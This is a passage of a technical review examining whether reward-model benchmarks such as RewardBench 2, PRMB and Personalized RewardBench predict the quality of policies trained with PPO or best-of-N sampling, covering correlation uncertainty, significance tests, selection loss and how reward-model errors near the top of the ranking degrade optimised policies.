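Malik and colleagues reran the Llama-based reward models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Lineage seems to matter even among closely related models, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu 3 models all descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The experiment didn't test whether a more distant relative would do even worse, because all the reward models used the policy's tokenizer. The evidence on training prompts is weaker. Reward model 17 follows the same recipe as reward model 2 but without the Tülu data, and its policy scores 1.9 points lower. However, reward model 17 was also trained on far fewer pairs.

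Without the three bad reward models, the correlation with PPO results also turns negative for other benchmarks. It goes from 0.85 to −0.72 for RM-Bench, from 0.78 to −0.72 for the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and from 0.89 to −0.29 for that benchmark's human-vote part. Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the bad reward models. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the human-vote part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, but without the three models it is 0.46.

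These figures don't support Ai2's claim about RLHF. The older RewardBench has the higher correlation with PPO results across all 17 reward models, and both benchmarks' correlations are negative across the 14. The figures fit the claim better for best-of-N, where the correlation across the 14 is 0.65 for RewardBench 2 and 0.43 for RewardBench, though gaps of this size may be due to chance with so few reward models.

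### Best-of-N and PPO reward different things

Best-of-16 and PPO results have a correlation of 0.85 across all 17 reward models, but −0.54 without the three bad ones. The evidence that best-of-N could substitute for training, using less compute, therefore depends on including those three.

The Llama-based reward models are the main reason. They are the best of the 14 at picking answers from the Tülu policy and the worst at training it. But the two outcomes are nearly unrelated even among the nine matched reward models, where the correlation is −0.11. Number 9 has the worst best-of-16 result of the nine, 48.0, and its policy is slightly above their average after PPO. (The two outcomes also average over different tests, seven for best-of-N and nine for PPO, so part of the disagreement may come from the tests.)

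If two outcomes disagree like this, no single score can predict both well. Suppose the correlation between the outcomes is $c$, and a benchmark has the same correlation $a$ with each of them. Three correlations among the same items have to be mutually consistent, which requires

$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

With $c = -0.54$, the limit is 0.48. The limit for PPO is lower if the benchmark predicts best-of-N better. If a benchmark's correlation with the best-of-16 results of these 14 reward models were 0.87, its correlation with their PPO results could be at most −0.05. Improving the benchmark's prompts or labels would not change this limit, because it depends on the outcomes. A developer choosing among these candidates would need separate scores for the two uses, or one score together with information about lineage.

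### Deciding which reward models to leave out

Researchers in machine translation met the same problem earlier. They judge automatic measures of translation quality by correlating them with human ratings across translation systems, often only 10 to 15. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recalculated the results of a 2019 competition without the outlying systems. BLEU, the standard measure, counts word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. For English to Kazakh, removing two of the 11 systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.85 to 0.58. For English to German, removing two of 22 lowered the correlation of another measure, YiSi-2, from 0.92 to −0.01.

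Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when one outlying system was removed, because most measures had scored that system too high. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the coefficient computed without outliers and recommend plotting the scores.

They identify outliers from the human ratings alone, because a system that is unusual only when its rating is compared with its automatic score may reveal a real error in the automatic measure. The rule discards any system whose distance from the median rating is more than 2.5 × 1.483 times the median of those distances. The 17 PPO results have a median of 59.5 and a median distance of 1.0, so the rule discards any policy more than 3.7 points from the median. This removes policies 11, 12 and 13 and narrowly keeps policy 14. The correlation with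 RewardBench 2 is then −0.15.

That is a poor selection for judging the benchmark. Because so many policies have nearly the same score, the rule treats a difference of 5 points as extreme and discards number 13, the benchmark's top scorer and its most serious mistake. It also keeps number 10, which had flipped labels. The rule is useful as a warning, but which reward models to leave out should depend on how they were built and whether a developer would consider using them.

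Using more reward models with a wider range of quality doesn't guarantee a high correlation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models, covering a range of performance levels, when measuring how far two benchmarks agree. The 17 reward models here meet both conditions. So do the 13 in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, chosen to span a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. That study trained four policies with each of the 13, three times each, and used another reward model's score as the true reward. The Spearman correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

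### Copying the recipe and not the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues' advice to copy a top reward model's recipe applies to PPO. Reward model number 2, for example, was made by applying the recipe of numbers 13 and 14 to the policy's own checkpoint, and training with it produced one of the best policies in the experiment. For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues accept that a developer can use the benchmark to choose a finished reward model.

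The PPO runs give a developer good reason to build the reward model from the policy's own family, but no reason to expect that a recipe with a benchmark score of 68 will train a better policy than one with a score of 55. Among the nine matched reward models, number 1 has the highest score, 68.5, and its policy reached 59.8. Number 8 scored 13 points lower and was trained only on the Tülu data, but its policy reached 60.7, the highest of all.

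## How certain the correlations are, and when one benchmark beats another

A correlation of 0.77 with downstream performance across nine reward models can't establish how well a benchmark will predict performance for other reward models of the same kind, even if the researchers chose the nine sensibly and none is an outlier. Noise in the policies' results also usually lowers the coefficient. Both problems matter more when comparing two benchmarks, because the gap between their coefficients is often smaller than the uncertainty in either.

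### Sampling error

The standard confidence interval for a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It stretches the scale of the coefficient so that sampling error is roughly normal, adds a margin on each side, and converts the two ends back:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96\,c}{\sqrt{n-b}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of reward models, and Pearson's coefficient has $c=1$ and $b=3$. For the correlation of 0.77 from the Chatbot Arena experiment, $\operatorname{artanh}(0.77)$ is 1.02 and the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{6}=0.80$. The interval runs from 0.22 to 1.82 on the stretched scale, which converts back to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95. The data are therefore consistent with a benchmark that predicts almost perfectly and with one that explains about 5% of the variation between policies.

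| Number of reward models | 95% interval around an observed 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.35 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.57 to 0.88 |
| 113 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

Spearman's coefficient needs a slightly wider margin, with $c=\sqrt{1+r^2/2}$. Kendall's has $c=\sqrt{0.437}$ and $b=4$.

Fisher's formula for a confidence interval assumes that both variables are roughly normally distributed. Across the 17 PPO runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results after training is 0.72, and the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.89. But dropping the one reward model with reversed preferences lowers the correlation to 0.21, well below that interval.

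Bootstrapping avoids the assumption. It draws a new sample from the original data, with repeats allowed, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Someone has to decide what to resample, though, and Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested the options on automatic measures of summary quality. Researchers validate those measures against human ratings, as they do in machine translation. Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and the input documents into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. Across three data sets, the results for whole systems were:

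| Method | Share of trials in which the interval held |
|---|---|
| Resampling documents only | 58–70% |
| Resampling systems only | 76–81% |
| Resampling both | 82–98% |
| Fisher's formula | 72–87% |

These figures slightly understate how well all the methods perform, because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error. Even a perfect 95% interval would contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. Intervals from resampling documents alone contain it far less often than that, because most of the uncertainty comes from which systems happen to be in the study. For reward models, the equivalent shortcut is to resample the benchmark's prompts and keep the same nine reward models.

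### Noise in the outcome

The policies' results would change somewhat if the same team repeated the experiment. The Chatbot Arena ratings came with intervals of about 10 points on each side, but these cover only uncertainty from the votes. The team trained only one policy with each reward model, so it is unknown how much results vary between training runs with the same reward model.

The reliability of an outcome is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between reward models and not noise. If the noise is unrelated to the benchmark scores, it lowers the correlation by a known factor, which psychologists call attenuation:

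$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{benchmark}}\times\text{reliability}_{\text{outcome}}}$$

A benchmark with thousands of prompts can have a reliability near 1. If its true correlation with the outcome is 0.9 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is $0.9\times\sqrt{0.5}=0.64$. A perfect benchmark would reach only 0.71. Wei and Jia (2021) point out in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that even a text-quality measure that gave the exact true quality of every system would have a correlation below 1 with a finite set of human ratings.

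The nine Chatbot Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 17 points and a standard error from voting of about 5. A rough estimate from these published figures puts their reliability at about 0.93, counting only voting noise, which would barely affect the correlation. In Malik and colleagues' study, the scores of the PPO policies from the nine matched reward models have a variance of 0.15, but the 0.8-point gap between the two policies whose reward models share a recipe implies a noise variance of about 0.32 (half the squared difference). An estimate from one pair is very rough, but this one is twice the variance that a benchmark would have to explain, so no benchmark could be expected to show a clear correlation with those nine results.

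Repeating the training runs would measure the noise directly. If one run per reward model gives a reliability of $R$, the average of $k$ runs has a reliability of $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$, so a reliability of 0.5 rises to 0.67 with two runs and 0.80 with four. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) uses this formula to find the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach. It compares which mathematics problems improve in 18 training runs on two small base models. Independent runs agree well enough on average that a predictor of their average gains could reach a correlation of about 0.9. But only 28% of the variance in a single run's gains is shared between runs on one base model, and 36% on the other. The finite number of sampled answers explains just 5% to 7%, and most of the rest is specific to the run. These figures probably overstate the noise in a correlation study,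 because the runs differ in data and algorithm as well as random seed, and gains on single problems are noisier than average scores. They still show that measuring each policy precisely can leave most of the noise in place.

When the total number of training runs is fixed, it is usually better to test more reward models than to repeat runs for each one. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, one run has a reliability of 0.5, and a team can do 18 runs. Nine reward models with two runs each give an expected coefficient of 0.73, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.94. Eighteen reward models with one run each give a lower expected coefficient, 0.64, but a narrower interval, from 0.24 to 0.85. The team still needs to repeat a few runs to estimate the reliability.

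Noise can lower a benchmark's observed correlation. Dividing the coefficient by the square root of the reliability corrects for this on average, but a bad guess at the reliability can produce a value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. With a reliability of 0.5, for example, an observed 0.77 would become 1.09. Noise may also be only a minor cause of a weak correlation. Wei and Jia examined how often automatic measures pick the wrong translation system from a pair. BERTScore, the best of the five, was wrong in 10.2% of cases, and 8.6 of those 10.2 percentage points would remain with unlimited human ratings and test data.

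### Two benchmarks with the same outcomes

Studies that introduce a benchmark often report that it correlates more strongly with results after training than an older benchmark does. The two correlations are dependent because they use the same policies' results, so if one policy got lucky on the final tests, both are affected. The two benchmarks' scores also tend to correlate with each other. Separate Fisher confidence intervals don't account for this dependence, and they can overlap even when the difference between the correlations is significant.

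Williams' test, from 1959, takes the dependence into account. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two benchmarks' correlations with the outcome and $r_{AB}$ their correlation with each other. Then

$$t=(r_A-r_B)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_A+r_B)^2}{4}(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

$$K=1-r_A^2-r_B^2-r_{AB}^2+2\,r_A r_B r_{AB}$$

and one compares $t$ with a t-distribution that has $n-3$ degrees of freedom. With nine reward models, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a $t$ of 2.45.

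Few differences between benchmarks are large enough to be statistically significant. Suppose one benchmark has a correlation of 0.60 with results after training, and a second benchmark correlates with the first at 0.80. With nine reward models, the second would need a correlation of about 0.88 with those results to be significantly better. With 113, it would need only 0.69. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, accuracy on human votes had a coefficient of 0.71 and accuracy on correctness had 0.60. The two measures correlate at 0.72, so $t$ is 0.5. Even the gap between 0.71 for votes and −0.05 for the ranking of whole models gives a $t$ of only about 2.1. The experiment is too small to establish which measure is best, though it may well have put them in the right order.

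Williams' test also assumes normally distributed data. Two paired resampling methods avoid that assumption. A paired bootstrap repeatedly samples reward models with replacement, recalculates both coefficients on the same sample, and records the difference. A permutation test assumes the benchmarks are equally good, so swapping their scores should make no difference. It puts both benchmarks on the same scale, swaps each reward model's two scores with probability one half, and recalculates the gap between the coefficients. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

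Deutsch and colleagues compared the tests' power, which is the chance that they detect a real difference. They took ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference, and made a worse version that looked at only some of the summary's words. With 16 summarisation systems, Williams' test and the paired bootstrap almost never detected that the full version was better. A permutation test that swapped scores summary by summary did best. Two reward-model benchmarks usually have different prompts, so a permutation test can only swap each reward model's overall scores. Swapping individual scores would work for two scoring rules on the same benchmark, such as plain accuracy and a version that weights errors by how much harm they do.

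Because the tests have low statistical power, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two benchmarks are equally good. With the number of reward models they can practically test, researchers can also rarely show that a new benchmark is better.

### A counselling benchmark against RewardBench 2

*PRMB* tests reward models on long courses of cognitive behavioural therapy. The better answer in each pair is the counsellor's own reply from the source case. The worse one comes from a language model told to introduce a subtle fault, such as not listening to the client. To check the benchmark, the paper has each reward model pick the best of 16 replies from each of four policies. The ranking of reward models by the results of this selection had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with the *PRMB* ranking (p ≈ 0.036) and 0.633 with the RewardBench 2 ranking (p ≈ 0.067). The paper concludes that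 *PRMB* offers the more reliable signal.

One p-value is below 0.05 and the other is above it, but that doesn't make the difference between the coefficients significant. The study probably used nine reward models, since both p-values fit that number and the leaderboard contains nine that output a score. If so, the sum of squared rank differences is 36 for *PRMB* and 44 for RewardBench 2. Swapping two neighbours in the RewardBench 2 ranking could remove that difference of 8 if their outcome ranks were four places apart.

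Williams' test requires the correlation between the two benchmarks, which the paper doesn't report, but the difference between their coefficients isn't significant whatever that correlation is. $t$ is highest, at 1.4, when the two rankings are as alike as possible, with only one pair of neighbours swapped. The test was designed for Pearson's coefficient, so it is only approximate for ranks. The interval for *PRMB*'s coefficient runs from −0.03 to 0.94.

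If the study did use those nine reward models, eight of them come from two series, Skywork and InternLM2. Four are different sizes of one Skywork model, and *PRMB* ranks those four exactly by size. Nine reward models this closely related provide less information than nine unrelated ones, and any benchmark that favours larger models could get part of the order right.

The outcome measure is also weak. It is a BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of the chosen reply match those of a real counsellor's reply. The paper acknowledges that this surface-level measure doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A good counsellor could answer the same client in very different words and get a low score. The benchmark's better answers are also counsellors' replies, so a preference for counsellors' writing style could inflate the correlation.

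### Six reward models and a score of 0.92

*Personalized RewardBench* claims a significantly higher correlation with downstream performance than two rival benchmarks, based on the six reward models listed in its appendix.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
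| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Benchmark accuracy is the average over the three subject areas. The outcomes are average scores from a judge that checks each answer against the user's personal criteria, the same criteria used to build the benchmark's pairs. Despite this advantage, the Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six items, a coefficient must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. A random ordering would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four, and 0.26 or more about one time in three. The interval around 0.37 runs from −0.65 to 0.92, and the competing benchmarks' coefficients, between 0.03 and 0.14, lie well inside it.

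The paper supports its rankings with confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, calculated over the roughly 800 to 1,100 test pairs in each subject area. It notes that the intervals are over pairs and not over the six reward models, and concludes that the rankings are robust. But extra test pairs don't add data points to the correlation. Even the benchmark ranking is less certain than the paper suggests, because three of the six reward models score within about one point of each other and the intervals extend about three points on each side.

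The paper also reports NDCG scores that look much more impressive, 0.918 for best-of-16 and 0.927 for PPO. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) comes from research on search engines, where the top few results matter most. The best of six reward models gets a gain of $2^6-1=63$, and the others get 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. Each gain is divided by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, using the model's position in the benchmark's ranking. NDCG is the sum of the results divided by the sum for the perfect order.

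A useless ranking can still score well above zero on NDCG. With these gains, a random order of the six reward models averages 0.70, and the exact reverse of the right order gets 0.50. The best reward model accounts for so much of the total that any order that puts it first gets about 0.90 or more, and no other order gets above 0.88. An NDCG of 0.92 therefore means that the benchmark put the best reward model first, which a random order does one time in six. The rival benchmarks' values, between 0.66 and 0.70, are close to the average for a random order.

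The benchmark's clearest mistake is its ranking of InternLM2 1.8B, which has by far the lowest accuracy but comes a close second on both outcomes. This mistake hardly affects NDCG because it is at the bottom of the benchmark's ranking.

The PPO results also look noisy. The policy trained with Skywork-V2 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society. The untrained policy had scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on all three. Training used no KL penalty, so some of these policies may have collapsed. The paper reports only one result per reward model and subject, so it is impossible to tell whether a second run would have collapsed too.

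### The best of many measures

The 0.77 was found by searching through 74 coefficients, so it could be due to chance. With nine reward models, a measure unrelated to downstream performance would still reach a correlation of 0.77 or more about 0.8% of the time. If all 74 coefficients came from such measures and were independent of each other, at least one would reach 0.77 about 43% of the time.

The measures aren't independent, though. If they were equivalent to ten independent measures, the figure would be 7%. The true number is unknown, but the ordinary p-value for the winner, about 0.015, is too low. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of attempts, would require a coefficient of about 0.91, but it is too strict for measures that overlap this much.

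The highest correlation among several measures tends to be an overestimate, even if every measure is useful. Suppose ten independent measures each have a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. With nine reward models, the highest of the ten observed correlations will typically be about 0.83. A second study would find a much lower correlation for that measure, even though its true correlation is still 0.5.

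Researchers can also choose how to compute the correlation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 ways to correlate automatic text measures with human ratings and found that any two of them ranked the measures differently. Methods that average each system's scores before correlating them were the worst at telling measures apart and gave the least stable rankings. Studies of PPO and DPO have little alternative to these methods, because a trained policy's quality can be matched only to the reward model as a whole, not to individual benchmark prompts.

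Researchers would solve the problem by fixing the measure and the coefficient before training any policies. Otherwise, they can choose the measure on some reward models and test it on others. Duan does this for predictors of training gains, choosing the best predictor without using the run it is then tested on. Duan also takes the comparison checkpoint from a different family than the held-out run, since related runs resemble each other. With reward models, this would mean holding out a whole series, such as all the Skywork models, rather than one size at a time.

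### Comparisons at realistic margins

Telling good reward models from terrible ones also raises a benchmark's correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured this effect for summarisation by calculating Kendall's coefficient only over pairs of systems with close automatic scores. For BERTScore on one data set, the coefficient fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth, so the share of correctly ordered pairs dropped from about 88% to 71%. New systems' reported improvements on ROUGE-1 are typically about 0.5 points. For pairs separated by no more than that, the coefficient was 0.08 on one data set and 0 on the other, hardly better than chance. There were few such pairs, so these estimates are uncertain.

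A benchmark paper could report the same figure for reward models within, say, two or five points of each other. The policies from such close pairs may be practically tied, however. RewardBench 2 correctly orders only 13 of the 35 untied pairs among the nine matched reward models, but most of the differences between those policies are small enough to be noise, so counting each pair as right or wrong mostly measures luck.

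Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit:

$$\text{SPA}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\big|p^{\,h}_{ij}-p^{\,m}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

In soft pairwise accuracy, $p^{\,h}_{ij}$ is the p-value for the claim that translation system $i$ is better than $j$ according to human ratings, and $p^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the same according to an automatic measure. A value near 0 means confidence that $i$ is better, a value near 1 means confidence that $j$ is better, and 0.5 means a tie. Suppose the measure strongly favors $i$, with a p-value of 0.02, and the human ratings are nearly tied, with a p-value of 0.45. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives the measure full credit, but gives it none if a few more ratings move the human p-value to 0.55. The same change lowers the soft score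 from 0.57 to 0.47.

Thompson and colleagues compared soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy on translation data from 2022 and 2023. The soft version was more stable when they removed systems, and using it increased the number of statistically significant differences between measures by 31% on average. It also breaks ties, giving all 21 measures different scores for English to German, where ordinary pairwise accuracy produced only 11 distinct scores.

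For reward models, $p^{\,m}$ could come from resampling benchmark prompts and $p^{\,h}$ from the policies' results. $p^{\,h}$ should account for variation between repeated training runs. If it reflects only the number of test questions or votes, a lucky training run will make one of two equally good reward models look clearly better, and a benchmark that correctly rates them as equal will score lower.

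### Held-out predictions and selection loss

Held-out predictions show how many points a developer can expect to gain, which a correlation doesn't. To make one, a developer leaves out a reward model, fits a line through the others' benchmark scores and outcomes, and uses the line to predict the omitted model's outcome. For the nine matched reward models and RewardBench 2, these predictions miss by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.36 for predicting the average outcome of the other eight. The benchmark score adds practically nothing here, though it might help with more varied candidates.

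Most developers will pick one candidate, so they need to know how much quality they would lose with a bad pick rather than a forecast for every candidate. Selection loss measures this as the quality of the best available policy minus the quality of the policy trained with the benchmark's top scorer. The 94% regret for RewardBench 2, mentioned earlier, is this loss as a percentage of the available gain. The natural comparison is the average loss from picking at random.

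| Experiment | Benchmark or measure | Correlation | Loss with the top scorer | Average loss with a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | Accuracy on votes | 0.71 | 0 | 26 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | Ranking of whole models | −0.05 | 43 | 26 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO, all 17 | RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO, nine matched | RewardBench 2 | −0.26 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
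| Ivison and colleagues, PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | RewardBench | −0.35 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, PPO | Its own accuracy | 0.37 (Spearman) | 0 | 0.14 |

The losses are in each study's own units, so only figures in the same row are comparable. RewardBench 2 has the highest correlation in the table, but a developer who used it to choose among all 17 reward models would have done worse than by picking at random, even though three of the 17 were deliberately bad. *Personalized RewardBench* has an insignificant correlation but a loss of zero.

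A loss of zero is weak evidence here because it depends on a single pick. Without InternLM2 7B, the top scorer on *Personalized RewardBench* would be Skywork-V2 8B, whose policy scored 0.142, while the best remaining policy scored 0.329. That loss of 0.187 is slightly worse than the average loss of 0.168 from a random pick among the remaining five. Averaging over all 20 possible shortlists of three from the six reward models gives a steadier figure. Picking the top scorer from each shortlist loses 0.058 on average, compared with 0.107 for a random pick. On these results, using the benchmark would have roughly halved the loss from picking at random, but the shortlists all reuse the same six policies, and another round of training could change the figure considerably.

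## Accurate reward models whose few errors ruin the policy

Larger samples of reward models and repeated training runs would make these correlations more certain, but ranking accuracy would still count all wrong pairs equally. Optimisation depends mostly on the answers with the highest scores, so a reward model with very few errors can still ruin a policy if those errors are among the highest-scoring answers.

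Suppose a policy can write 100 different answers to a prompt, all equally likely, with true qualities from 1 to 100. Reward model A orders them correctly except that it puts the worst answer on top. It gets 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%. Reward model B orders them correctly except that it reverses the order of the worst fifty. It gets 1,225 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. Yet a policy fully optimised against A always writes the worst answer, while one fully optimised against B always writes the best.

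With best-of-N sampling, the results depend on N:

| N | Average quality with A | Average quality with B | Chance that A picks the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 2% |
| 4 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 4% |
| 16 | 80.8 | 94.6 | 15% |
| 64 | 52.5 | 98.9 | 47% |
| 256 | 8.5 | 99.9 | 92% |

A is better than B when N is 2 or 3, but worse from N = 4 onwards. A's results peak at N = 9 and then decline, because a larger sample is more likely to include the one bad answer.

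### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Real reward models make many errors of different kinds, so we need experiments to find out how much accuracy misses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. A substitute's accuracy is how often it orders the answers in RewardBench the same way as the true reward.

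Wen and colleagues optimised a policy against each reward model with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO, without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome as

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the substitute, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised against the true reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means that using the substitute cost nothing, and a negative value means that the policy got worse.

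| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

If the relation is linear, accuracy explains 57% of the variation in best-of-N outcomes and 41% in PPO outcomes. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could therefore lose quite different shares of the possible gain.

Part of the reason is that accuracy is symmetric. If reward model 3 agrees with reward model 7 on 80% of pairs, then 7 also agrees with 3 on 80%. But optimising against 3 when 7 is the true reward can cause a different loss from optimising against 7 when 3 is the true reward, and the measured outcomes had no obvious symmetry. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the difference.

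Overoptimisation also varied when accuracy was similar. True reward hardly fell as N grew when the reward model trained on unflipped labels served as the truth, but it fell with nearly all the substitutes when the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped did.

The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they carry much less information than 90 independent results. Random flips are also a mild kind of error because they don't teach a reward model a preference that a policy can exploit on prompt after prompt, such as one for long answers or a particular style. Accuracy might predict results less well for reward models with such preferences. Wen and colleagues also scored publicly available reward models on RewardBench and used them for best-of-32 sampling, with GPT-4o grading the chosen answers. Higher accuracy again tended to go with better results, but reward models with similar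 accuracy gave noticeably different results.

### Changing the test answers

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those of the policy that the reward model will train. Switching to the policy's own answers had mixed results in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It raised the Spearman correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered the correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64.

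The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked each prompt's answers by true reward, then built pairs from different parts of the ranking. For PPO, accuracy predicted outcomes best when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-N, pairing a middling answer with a poor one worked best. They attribute this difference to PPO's more aggressive optimisation, which leads the policy to write answers near the top of the ranking, where the reward model has to be right.

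Changing the prompts had mixed effects:

- With best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, while accuracy in other subjects reached at most 0.34.
- With PPO, accuracy in mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with results in mathematics, less than accuracy on safety prompts had. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO training.
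- Rewriting a growing share of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation for PPO. Best-of-N was less sensitive, at least when the rewriting kept the meaning.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, but the correlation already varied by about 0.04 between two-answer test sets with different sampled answers. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. However, ranking five answers requires more comparisons than ranking two, and when Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons, the extra answers no longer helped significantly with PPO.

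### When accuracy would be enough

There is a simple case in which accuracy determines the outcome. Suppose the score is the true reward plus noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Wen and colleagues derive the relation between accuracy $a$ and the share $d$ of the policy's score that is true reward. It simplifies to

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

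where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and not a policy. An accuracy of 75% gives $d = 0.5$, so half of any rise in the score is real, and 90% gives $d = 0.90$. When Wen and colleagues compared the formula with their best-of-N results, some reward models were far from the predicted curve, which they attribute to other kinds of error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study errors that depend on an answer's quality. They assume that the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model rearranges the answers along the same scale. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of an answer with score $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the KL divergence is only 1.3, about the same as for best-of-9, but an answer at the top of the scale gets 148 times the weight of one in the middle, so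 errors in the lower half hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model that orders only the top 10% correctly gets close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

The damage depends on the true quality of the misplaced answers as well as their score. A reward model that reverses the order of the top 14% of answers is also 98% accurate, the same as A, but fully optimising against it produces an answer that is still better than 86% of what the starting policy writes. A does far more damage with a single mistake because the answer it ranks highest is terrible.

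Zhang and colleagues also report training results that fit the theory. For the reward, a judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They improved the rubrics by having GPT-4.1 look for differences between two answers, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and measured how often it beat a stronger version of the model. The win rate on health questions was 26.5% when the two answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.4% when they came from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In finance, the rates were 42.2% and 39.1%. GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers, so preferences shared by the rubrics and the judge may have contributed, but scores on a health test with criteria written by experts rose too, from 0.291 to 0.316.

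### Coverage and regret

"Low training error does not guarantee low regret", according to the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues. Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the reward model instead of the true reward.

A short calculation shows why. Let $e(y)$ be the difference between an answer's score and its true reward, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average of $e^2$ over answers from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a policy $\pi$ after optimisation, the average size of the error satisfies

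$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

$C$ is 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers the starting policy rarely writes. For best-of-N sampling it is $N^2/(2N-1)$, roughly $N/2$. With N = 256, an error of typical size 0.05 on the starting policy's answers can become an average error of 0.57 on the chosen ones. If the starting policy never writes some answer, $\varepsilon$ does not measure the error on that answer.

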